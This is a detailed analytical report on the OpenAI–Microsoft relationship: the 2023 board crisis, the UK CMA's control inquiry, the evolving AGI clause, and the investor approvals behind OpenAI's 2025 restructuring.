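The directors handled the dismissal badly. In public, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nadella testified that he never got a more specific explanation, and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He based much of his memo on what Murati had told him, and did not check her claims with several of the people named in the memo. He also had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". A fuller explanation might have kept some of the staff on the board's side, but the board would have had to publish accusations that it had not fully checked.

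By the end of the weekend, the directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and losing most of the company's employees. Sutskever said he voted to reinstate Altman because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the court, Piedmont Exedra reported. Loyalty and money largely explain why employees threatened to leave, but Microsoft's offer is the best available explanation for why the directors had to believe that nearly everyone could leave at once.

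McCauley had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". Altman later conceded on a 2024 podcast that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". Musk's lawyer played the clip at trial (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). When OpenAI's own lawyer then questioned him, Altman said that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, which is formally correct.

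### Choosing the new directors

While Altman negotiated his return on 21 November, he texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. The court released the names in May 2026, and GeekWire published them. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to both Greene and Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. He acknowledged under oath that his reason was their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. This is an ordinary concern for an investor but has little to do with who would best oversee a charity.

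Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined in March 2024. But Microsoft did not get its way on Summers, whom its president, Brad Smith, thought "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers was on the board eight days later.

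GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The CMA found that Microsoft was consulted only indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive". Summers's appointment supports the CMA's view, though Altman asked for Microsoft's acceptance first. The cases of Greene and Gordon are weaker evidence of a veto than they appear, because nothing shows that the directors would have chosen either of them without Microsoft's involvement.

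When asked why none of his candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. OpenAI partly made up for this in August 2024 by appointing to its board Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who now chairs the board's safety committee.

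Microsoft also wanted more warning next time. On 20 November Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance, but he did not say whether it wanted a board seat (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). The enlarged board would have no seat for Microsoft or any other investor, according to reports cited in *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals* (Meyer, 2023).

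In December 2023 Microsoft got the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board, which it held for about seven months, until July 2024. The CMA describes the right as "relinquished" in one paragraph and "removed" in another, and doesn't explain either description. By that July the CMA had been examining the partnership for half a year, so Microsoft had an obvious reason to look less involved. No published evidence connects the observer with any decision OpenAI made.

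### Why the CMA had to look for control

The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023. It suspected that Microsoft's part in Altman's return might reflect increased control over OpenAI. If so, Microsoft might be able to keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and software makers.

The CMA already believed that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019. It had not investigated then because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the $10 billion investment. The CMA took no action on that deal either, reasoning that Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new agreements had not changed its position.

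By the end of 2023 it was too late for the CMA to review Microsoft's initial gain of influence over OpenAI. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, meaning that it could decide OpenAI's commercial policy. Even heavy, frequent influence short of that would not have given the CMA power to intervene.

### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither de facto control nor material influence over it. OpenAI said that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. The CMA cites OpenAI papers of December 2023 and May 2024 for this position. But Microsoft accepted in its submission of 7 May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019.

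On 23 September 2024 OpenAI took a very different position. It told the CMA that Microsoft had something "in relation to five critical inputs", but the published decision redacts both what Microsoft had and the names of the inputs. The CMA calls the inputs "potential levers" and notes that OpenAI gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. They probably include computing, money and intellectual property, since the CMA organised its own analysis around these.

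OpenAI's interests had also changed. In December 2023 it relied on Microsoft for nearly all its computing and most of its capital, and it had just come through a crisis with Microsoft's help. By September 2024 it was about to raise $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors, and was discussing a restructuring. Microsoft had a right over that restructuring, and OpenAI believed Microsoft was using the right as leverage. A regulator's interest in Microsoft's power had therefore become useful to OpenAI, so both of OpenAI's accounts need checking against the companies' internal documents.

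In March 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI each described the consent provisions in their contract to the CMA in similar terms. "However", the CMA wrote, their internal documents revealed "numerous instances" of something it then redacted. The wording suggests that the provisions mattered more in practice than the companies had admitted.

### How the CMA weighed the evidence

Section 3.4 of the decision considers three possible sources of control.

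On *investment and governance*, the CMA considered Microsoft's regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and its influence as the largest funder, as well as its few formal rights. It cited a strategy document that senior Microsoft managers wrote on 25 August 2023, less than three months before Altman's dismissal, but redacted the options they were considering. On the other hand, the nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten by January 2025, and Altman was its only executive. OpenAI had also found other funding, including a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks.

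The evidence on computing was stronger. The CMA concluded that control of supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". It cited the same August 2023 document as a sign that Microsoft was in a position to do something with that supply, but the verb that would show what is missing from the text. It also found that Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The description of that conduct is deleted, but this is one of the few places where the CMA describes an effect on OpenAI's business and not only a capacity to cause one. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft when Microsoft's exclusivity was loosened in January 2025, but the CMA thought that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

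On *intellectual property*, the CMA weighed the exclusive licence and the consent provisions against cases in which OpenAI had acted independently, several of them supplied by Microsoft. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which was aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and in May 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive. These are good examples of independence in products, but weaker evidence of whether OpenAI could act against Microsoft on something that needed Microsoft's consent.

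The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but not the power to determine it. OpenAI had found new investors, computing suppliers and commercial partners in ways that did not suit Microsoft. Macfarlanes concluded that an investor accused of de facto control should look for decisions the other company made against the investor's interests. An investor that sometimes loses a disagreement is therefore in a better legal position than one that never does, even if it wins the disagreements it cares about most.

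### Political pressure and the open questions

The CMA closed the inquiry on 5 March 2025, after 15 months. Six weeks earlier the UK government, which wanted its regulators to do more for economic growth, had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The campaign group Foxglove complained that the CMA had left the case unresolved for more than a year and then dropped it within weeks of Gurr's arrival. The law firm Macfarlanes thought the facts supported the outcome, but that the CMA might have been relieved to avoid a contentious merger review while ministers were focused on growth and investment.

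The CMA attributed its decision to changes in the partnership. It gave particular weight to the new computing terms, which Microsoft announced in the same week that the government replaced the CMA's chair, so the timing is consistent with both the CMA's explanation and a political motive. The published reasoning is coherent without a political motive, because OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft for computing is relevant to the legal test. But outsiders cannot check how close the case was, because the strongest evidence of Microsoft's influence is mostly deleted from the published text. Macfarlanes also raised the possibility that the companies had changed their terms partly in response to the inquiry. If they did, the CMA helped reduce OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft without establishing that it had the power to act.

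Microsoft told CIO Dive that it welcomed the CMA's "careful and prudent consideration of the commercial realities". The CMA found that it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It said that closing the case did not mean there were no concerns.

The CMA's decision also covered only the position in March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft did not "currently" control OpenAI's policy, but never ruled on whether Microsoft had done so in November 2023 or at any other time before the computing terms changed. Its findings about the five days in November suggest influence rather than control, but its reliance on "recent developments" suggests that the answer might have been less clear a year earlier. Nor could it assess the effect of OpenAI's plan, announced in December 2024, to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It noted that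 the size of Microsoft's stake in the new company, and the rights attached to it, were still uncertain.

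## The clause that tied Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence

Unlike most of the unusual terms in Microsoft's contracts, which limited OpenAI, the AGI clause limited Microsoft. From 2019 until April 2026, though its terms changed, the clause made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. By 2025 the two companies were fighting over it because OpenAI's board had the power to declare when that had happened.

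### Licensing only what came before AGI

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment in July 2019, it said that it needed a lot of money for computing, and that building a product to earn it would mean changing its focus. Instead, OpenAI wrote, "we intend to license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would pay for the research by commercialising these weaker systems. The nonprofit would keep AGI, which OpenAI expected to be far more valuable and dangerous, and would decide what to do with it.

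At first OpenAI also claimed a wider freedom to refuse licences. Greg Brockman told Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not license even a pre-AGI system if that went against its mission. OpenAI gave up much of that freedom over the next four years as it granted Microsoft an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property. This left the exclusion for AGI as the main limit on Microsoft's rights.

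The clause excluding AGI from Microsoft's rights limited who could use the technology. It complemented the cap on investors' returns, which dealt with the money AGI would earn. OpenAI told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to humanity.

The clause's effect depended on what counted as AGI. TechYes quoted the companies' 2019 contract as defining it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is nearly the same as the definition in OpenAI's charter. The definition includes no test. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages. Whether physical work counts also matters a great deal. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", which would be much easier for a language model to meet, but neither the charter's definition nor the contract's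 contains the word "cognitive".

The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said at the time that an AGI system fell outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, which applied only to pre-AGI technology. Some accounts sound more drastic, such as Willison (2026), who writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become "null and void" once AGI arrived. OpenAI's description is probably more reliable, since the CMA also lists AGI as an exclusion from the licence. If so, Microsoft would have lost access to the new system and its successors but kept the models it already had.

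The exclusion applied only to Microsoft. The published terms did not stop OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary from selling AGI to customers, so the nonprofit's board would have needed other means to restrain the subsidiary.

Microsoft did not resist the clause much in 2019. According to The Information, its executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### A definition in dollars

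The companies added a very different test in a 2023 agreement. The Information reported it in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

Maxwell (2024), in *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*, treated the reported $100 billion threshold as a real definition at last. It is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it still requires a forecast, because a system can have the *ability* to generate $100 billion before it has earned anything. The reported wording also gives no period over which the system must generate the money. OpenAI could have used projections to argue that a system met the threshold, and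 Microsoft could have refused to accept them until the money was earned.

The dollar test is also a poor measure of danger. A popular chatbot well short of human ability could earn $100 billion over enough years, while a system that outperforms people at nearly everything might earn much less if three competitors sell something similar. The test does make sense as protection for an investor. Microsoft's maximum return was $92 billion, so it would lose access to OpenAI's newest systems at about the point when those systems could repay it in full.

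Microsoft's maximum return rose every year from 2025, so the threshold OpenAI had to meet under the AGI test may have risen too. It would have risen if the test followed the investors' entitlements, but not if the contract fixed the sum at the 2023 level.

Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract had two tests for AGI, which would explain why a profit test existed even though many reports said OpenAI's board could decide the question alone. Under the first test, the board could declare AGI by the charter's definition without anyone's permission, which would cut Microsoft off from the AGI and from revenue it produced. The second test, added in the 2023 terms, was for "sufficient AGI". It depended on profit, and Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had met it. This account fits the other reports better than either test does alone, though it leaves unclear exactly which rights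 depended on which test. It may also bear on the suggestion by Musk's lawyer at trial that the 2023 terms had removed the AGI exclusion. Because the licence was due to end in 2030 anyway, a $100 billion profit threshold came close to removing the exclusion in practice.

### Whether OpenAI could declare AGI, and whether it should

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft wanted to keep using OpenAI's technology, but its access ran only to 2030 and would end sooner if OpenAI's board declared AGI, so each company had leverage over the other.

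Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would call a high-performing model AGI to escape the contract. Windows Central pointed out that Microsoft could sue OpenAI for acting in bad faith, but the case might drag on. A judge or jury would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. Until the ruling, neither company could have been sure who was entitled to the newest models, and OpenAI would have been fighting its main supplier of computing in court while trying to raise money.

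Both chief executives also undermined the term in public. In a February 2025 podcast, Nadella dismissed the idea of a lab awarding itself an AGI milestone. That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", The Decoder reported. Nadella's view suited Microsoft, which would keep its access as long as nobody could credibly claim the milestone. Altman's remark is harder to explain as bargaining, because it could have been used against him in court if OpenAI had later declared that it had reached AGI.

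An unpublished paper by OpenAI researchers became part of the dispute. Wired reported that *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities* graded AI systems on a scale without committing to a single definition of AGI. A draft from September 2024 placed most of OpenAI's models at the first level, with some approaching the second. Some of Wired's sources said that such specific statements could make it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later, and that the partnership with Microsoft was one reason for holding the paper back. Another source said the paper had not met OpenAI's technical standards.

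If OpenAI had published a scale that put its best models near the bottom and then declared AGI a year later, Microsoft's lawyers could have used the paper as strong evidence against the declaration. If that concern delayed the paper, a commercial clause held back research that would have helped outsiders judge how capable AI systems were becoming. But the sources are anonymous and disagree about the motive, so this is at most a plausible case of the clause changing one of OpenAI's decisions.

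Whether OpenAI should have declared AGI is separate from whether it could have won in court. An honest declaration would have served the clause's purpose, but an early one made to improve OpenAI's position in a commercial negotiation would have used up the nonprofit's protection on a system that did not need it and made a later, more serious declaration less believable. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force.

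### The expert panel of October 2025

The companies settled the dispute in the agreement of 28 October 2025, which also gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27% in the restructured company. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Fortune called the panel a win for Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer end any of Microsoft's rights just by declaring AGI itself.

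The panel could protect Microsoft from a premature declaration, but it had no published power to act if OpenAI declared too late or never. A board comfortable with the existing arrangements could have made no declaration. OpenAI's announcement also left out who would choose the experts, what standard they would apply and how long they could take. Four months later the companies referred to a "contractual definition of AGI" without publishing it.

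The agreement divided Microsoft's rights into groups, and AGI affected each of them differently.

Microsoft's licence to *models and products* now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement did not explain. This was the biggest change in the clause's history, because OpenAI had since 2019 presented AGI as excluded from what Microsoft would get. AGI would now end only the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights and its position as the exclusive cloud provider for OpenAI's API (the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models).

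*Research* rights covered the confidential methods that OpenAI used to develop its models. They would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. They excluded model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models, all of which Microsoft would keep. After the research rights expired, Microsoft could have kept running and adapting OpenAI's models but would no longer have been entitled to learn how OpenAI made new ones.

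The research category included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, an article in The Verge, stressed that Microsoft could therefore reach systems that OpenAI never meant to release. The same wording seems to have preserved a small part of the original safeguard. Microsoft's right to an AGI system would apparently have ended if OpenAI had kept the system in-house and the panel had verified it as AGI, but Microsoft could have used the system through 2032 if OpenAI had sold it as a product.

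OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, "though payments will be made over a longer period of time". Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* read this as meaning that the arrangement would end at verification but some payments would continue afterwards. It could also mean that OpenAI would spread the same payments over more years. Either way, OpenAI now had a direct financial reason to seek verification, and Microsoft had one to hope that it failed.

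Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, apparently a ceiling on their size. The companies set these thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Because the limit depended on OpenAI's declaration and not on the panel's verification, a declaration might have lifted it even if the panel later rejected the claim.

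On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still stood. The definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", OpenAI (2026) wrote, and so did the exclusive licence and the revenue share. Under these terms, which lasted until 27 April 2026, OpenAI would still declare AGI and the panel would still check the declaration, with the same consequences for Microsoft as in October.

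### What the April 2026 agreement ended

The companies announced another amendment on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", unless the total reaches a cap first. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

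Under these terms, reaching AGI clearly no longer has two of its earlier effects. It cannot stop the revenue share, because the payments have a fixed final year and do not depend on technical progress. It also cannot end Microsoft's exclusive licence, because Microsoft no longer has one. OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud provider, so the API exclusivity has also ended.

The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the expert panel, so the rest is inference. Willison concluded that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and The Verge reached the same conclusion. They are probably right about the clause as a whole. But the announcement also leaves out the research rights, the safety guardrails and the compute thresholds, and it describes an amended agreement, in which terms that the companies did not change would normally continue. Microsoft's research rights may therefore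 still run until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, which would leave the panel with only that verification to do. The companies may equally have dropped this role, since they said that the amendment would simplify the partnership.

Both companies gave something up on revenue. Under the October terms, OpenAI might have ended its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, but the companies had published no other end date. The April terms removed that early exit and gave the payments a final date and a maximum. Microsoft's payments became near-certain until 2030, but it gave up the possibility of being paid for longer. There were other reasons to renegotiate. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, wrote that Microsoft had "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's February deal with Amazon, although it took no legal action.

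### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027

Suppose that OpenAI declares AGI on 1 January 2027 and any panel required by the terms agrees on 1 July. The first licence of 2019 lasted only one year, so the first column applies the principle behind the 2019 deal as if it were still in force.

| | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Nobody, for the published terms |
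| Models and products | Microsoft keeps earlier technology but gets no AGI | Microsoft gets both through 2032 | Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 |
| Research methods | No separate published term | Rights end on 1 July 2027 | Unpublished, possibly as in October 2025 |
| Revenue share | None announced | Ends on 1 July 2027, with some payments possibly later | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |
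| Exclusive licence | Does not extend to AGI | Ends | Had already ended |

Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft would be left with models that OpenAI was about to make obsolete, and its only remedy would be to challenge the AGI declaration in court. Under the October 2025 terms, it would have rights to the AGI itself for another five and a half years, assuming OpenAI released it as a product, but would lose access to research methods three and a half years early.

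If the revenue share cost OpenAI a hypothetical $10 billion a year, verification in July 2027 would save it three and a half years of payments, or $35 billion, under the October terms. Under the April terms, verification would save it nothing, although OpenAI might stop paying before the end of 2030 if it reached the cap. Under the October terms, it would have been hard for either company to discuss a new model's abilities without thinking about the payments.

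Microsoft would also keep its shares in all three cases. Even under the 2019 terms, it could have profited, up to the cap on its return, from an AGI it was not allowed to use.

### A safeguard for the mission, or a bargaining tool

There are reasons to take the clause seriously. OpenAI could use it without Microsoft's agreement, at least under the charter's definition, and the people who held that power had a legal duty to the nonprofit. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return and saying goodbye, with the investors unable to do anything because "that is what they agreed to". Microsoft also spent months negotiating over the clause in 2025, which suggests that it had some force, since a company does not usually do this over a right that it thinks the other side could never use.

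But that is also what one would expect if the clause was mainly a bargaining tool. A threat can be useful in a negotiation even when carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides. To protect the mission, the board would have had to use the clause at the right moment and then withstand the consequences, including a lawsuit and a hostile partner that still supplied much of its computing. The board quickly reversed its firing of Altman in November 2023, which gives some reason to doubt that it would have held firm.

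The clause also had a weakness that a braver board could not have fixed, because it relied on AGI being clearly different from the systems before it. If progress is gradual, the last system before the line is nearly as capable as the first one after it, and Microsoft would have been entitled to the earlier one. Microsoft also had a right to learn how OpenAI built its technology and to place its own staff inside the lab, so by the time of a declaration, Microsoft might have been only months away from building an equivalent. The exclusion would have protected much more if AGI had arrived in a sudden jump that Microsoft could not follow.

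The clause had some use, but by 2025 it was probably worth more to OpenAI in negotiation than to the public as a barrier. No published evidence shows that it ever kept a system from Microsoft. Its clearest effect was on the October 2025 agreement, in which Microsoft obtained the panel and the right to use models developed after AGI. OpenAI gave up most of what the clause had originally protected in that agreement, not in the April 2026 one. Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring in the same deal, but the published terms do not show how much of the concession was made in exchange for that support.

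## The investor approvals behind OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The new company would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science, but it would no longer control the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the conversion, noted that OpenAI had not committed the new company to the nonprofit's mission.

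OpenAI changed the plan on 5 May 2025 so that the nonprofit would keep control. Altman told employees that OpenAI made the decision after talks with civic leaders and with the offices of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Neither account describes investors as having a role in the reversal.

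The revised plan still replaced capped returns with ordinary shares, the change investors wanted most. But it needed Microsoft's approval, which took almost six more months.

### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval

Under the 2019 partnership terms, Microsoft held a veto over "major decisions", including conversion to a public benefit corporation, because it had contributed most of the outside investors' capital. GeekWire reported that Wetter, the Microsoft deals executive, acknowledged at the 2026 trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital and so held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, pointed out that every limited partner had the same right and that Microsoft had no majority on the board. That is accurate, but the investors who contributed the other 2% could not approve or block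 anything.

The new investors who put billions into OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 apparently gained no direct say in the restructuring. Bass and Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Microsoft is key holdout for OpenAI restructuring plan*, cites two unnamed people who said that only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had one. Another source said that Microsoft was the only investor with which OpenAI was negotiating. The form of the newer investments may explain this. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor that led the 2025 round, was buying "convertible interest rights" that would turn into shares after the conversion, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It may not have counted as a voting partner before then.

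OpenAI also had to agree with Microsoft on how many shares Microsoft's capped claim on profits was worth. The newer investors' contracts already specified how much equity they would receive, according to a Financial Times article in The Irish Times (2025).

Three people with direct knowledge of Microsoft's talks with OpenAI told the Financial Times that Microsoft was offering to accept a smaller stake in exchange for access to technology OpenAI developed after 2030, when Microsoft's licence was due to end. Bass and Ghaffary's sources said the revenue share was also under discussion. The Decoder's *OpenAI's restructuring stalls*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the talks stalled later in the year over Microsoft's access to the API, its intellectual property rights and the AGI clause.

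None of these subjects has much to do with whether OpenAI should be a public benefit corporation. Microsoft's approval right covered OpenAI's structure, but because OpenAI could not finish restructuring without Microsoft's signature, Microsoft could ask for changes to almost any other contract between them. OpenAI had already complained to the CMA about this kind of leverage. But OpenAI also wanted to reopen some of the contracts because they limited where it could buy computing and sell its models, so a combined negotiation had advantages for it as well.

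Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is only weak evidence that the approval right did not matter, because OpenAI had little reason to submit a formal request before it knew the answer, and Microsoft could get what it wanted by delaying approval.

### Money that depended on the conversion

OpenAI's funding terms made it costly to delay the restructuring. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from SoftBank, Microsoft and several venture capital firms. The Financial Times reported that these investors could recoup some or all of their money if OpenAI failed to convert, and press reports at the time gave a deadline of two years. These contracts are not public, but SoftBank published the main terms of a larger deal it signed on 31 March 2025.

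| | October 2024 round | SoftBank's 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $6.6 billion | Up to $40 billion |
| What OpenAI had to do | Convert to a public benefit corporation | Recapitalise its "economic waterfall" |
| Deadline | October 2026, according to press reports | End of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances |
| Money at risk | Up to $6.6 billion, repayable | $20 billion that OpenAI would not receive |
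| Source | Unnamed people | SoftBank's announcement |

A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its investors, and recapitalising it meant replacing the capped claims. SoftBank would pay $10 billion unconditionally in April 2025. In December, it would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had met the condition, or $10 billion more if it had not.

Other reports give different amounts. The Decoder reported that SoftBank could withdraw $10 billion. This figure probably counts only SoftBank's own money, since SoftBank planned for co-investors to supply $10 billion of the full $40 billion. The Financial Times reported that investors in the 2025 round could also ask for money back, but SoftBank's announcement mentions only the smaller second payment.

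These conditions made Microsoft's approval more valuable. If the talks had run past the deadline, OpenAI could have lost $20 billion, while Microsoft would have kept its existing licence until 2030. Delay would therefore have hurt Microsoft less than OpenAI. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported, again from unnamed sources, that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on that contract. Refusing outright was less attractive to Microsoft, because it had a large interest in OpenAI's success and its returns would have remained capped.

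Microsoft had also joined the October 2024 round, so on the reported terms it could have blocked the conversion and then asked for a refund. The refund would have been small, since Bloomberg put Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion, only $750 million more than its three main investments combined.

The deadline gave more leverage to everyone whose approval OpenAI needed, including the attorneys general, who could have sued to stop the conversion. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit might have lasted beyond December.

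On 11 September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a preliminary deal in a non-binding memorandum (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s deal with Microsoft could pave the way for a potential IPO*). The same day, OpenAI said that its nonprofit would receive equity worth at least $100 billion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) described the negotiations with Microsoft as "painful". The final agreement followed on 28 October. SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

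### Windsurf and the antitrust threat

Two disputes became public during the talks, and the important details of both come from unnamed sources.

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding software, for about $3 billion. Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot, and its contract with OpenAI gave it access to OpenAI's intellectual property. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to obtain Windsurf's technology through that contract. The purchase collapsed in July. According to Bloomberg's sources, Windsurf had not wanted Microsoft to have its technology either, and OpenAI could not get Microsoft to agree to an exception. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology and hire Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest.

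OpenAI confirmed only that its exclusive negotiating period had expired. If the anonymous accounts are right, Microsoft's licence led OpenAI to lose the acquisition even though Microsoft had no veto over it. But Windsurf's leaders also had an attractive offer from Google, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they would have stayed with OpenAI if Microsoft had agreed to the exception. Microsoft gained little from holding firm, since Google, one of its largest competitors, got the people and a licence to the technology.

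OpenAI did obtain such an exception for consumer hardware, which the October agreement excludes from Microsoft's rights. OpenAI had agreed in May to buy io, a device company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. Without the exclusion, Microsoft might have claimed access to whatever io designed.

The second dispute was potentially more serious. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour, which people involved regarded as a "nuclear option". This could have involved asking federal regulators to review the contract and running a public campaign. The companies responded with a joint statement that their partnership was productive and their talks were continuing. No complaint is known to have followed.

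The report is plausible because OpenAI had already complained about Microsoft to one regulator, the CMA, in September 2024. A public accusation would have been much riskier, since OpenAI still bought most of its computing from Microsoft and needed Microsoft's approval before the end of the year. The leak may have helped OpenAI by reminding Microsoft that regulators could read the contract. There is no evidence that the leak changed Microsoft's terms.

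### Who owns what after the conversion

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company is OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at closing.

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

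PPC Land reported that Microsoft had previously held 32.5% on an "as-converted" basis, which counts claims that are not yet shares as if they were. Dilution from two funding rounds accounts almost exactly for the fall in Microsoft's stake. SoftBank's round valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money, so the $40 billion invested bought about 13% of the company and would reduce a 32.5% stake to 28.2%. The October 2024 round, which raised $6.6 billion at a reported valuation of $157 billion, would reduce that to 27.0%.

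Microsoft may have given up equity for its longer licence by accepting a less favourable exchange rate in the conversion. Before then it owned a capped claim and no shares, so the 32.5% figure already depends on the rate that the companies agreed.

The agreement also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella acknowledged at trial that Microsoft now had a larger stake in the for-profit than the nonprofit did, and said this was because Microsoft had taken a risk.

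Ending the cap gave the nonprofit a larger share of OpenAI's first payouts in exchange for a smaller share of later ones. Musk's expert witness Schizer calculated that under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received $6.08 billion of the first $275 billion OpenAI paid out, and everything after that. It now has a 26% share of all payouts. If OpenAI pays out $275 billion in total, the nonprofit will get about $72 billion, almost twelve times as much as under the old terms. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit will get $260 billion instead of about $731 billion. It would get the same amount under either set of terms if OpenAI paid out about $363 billion.

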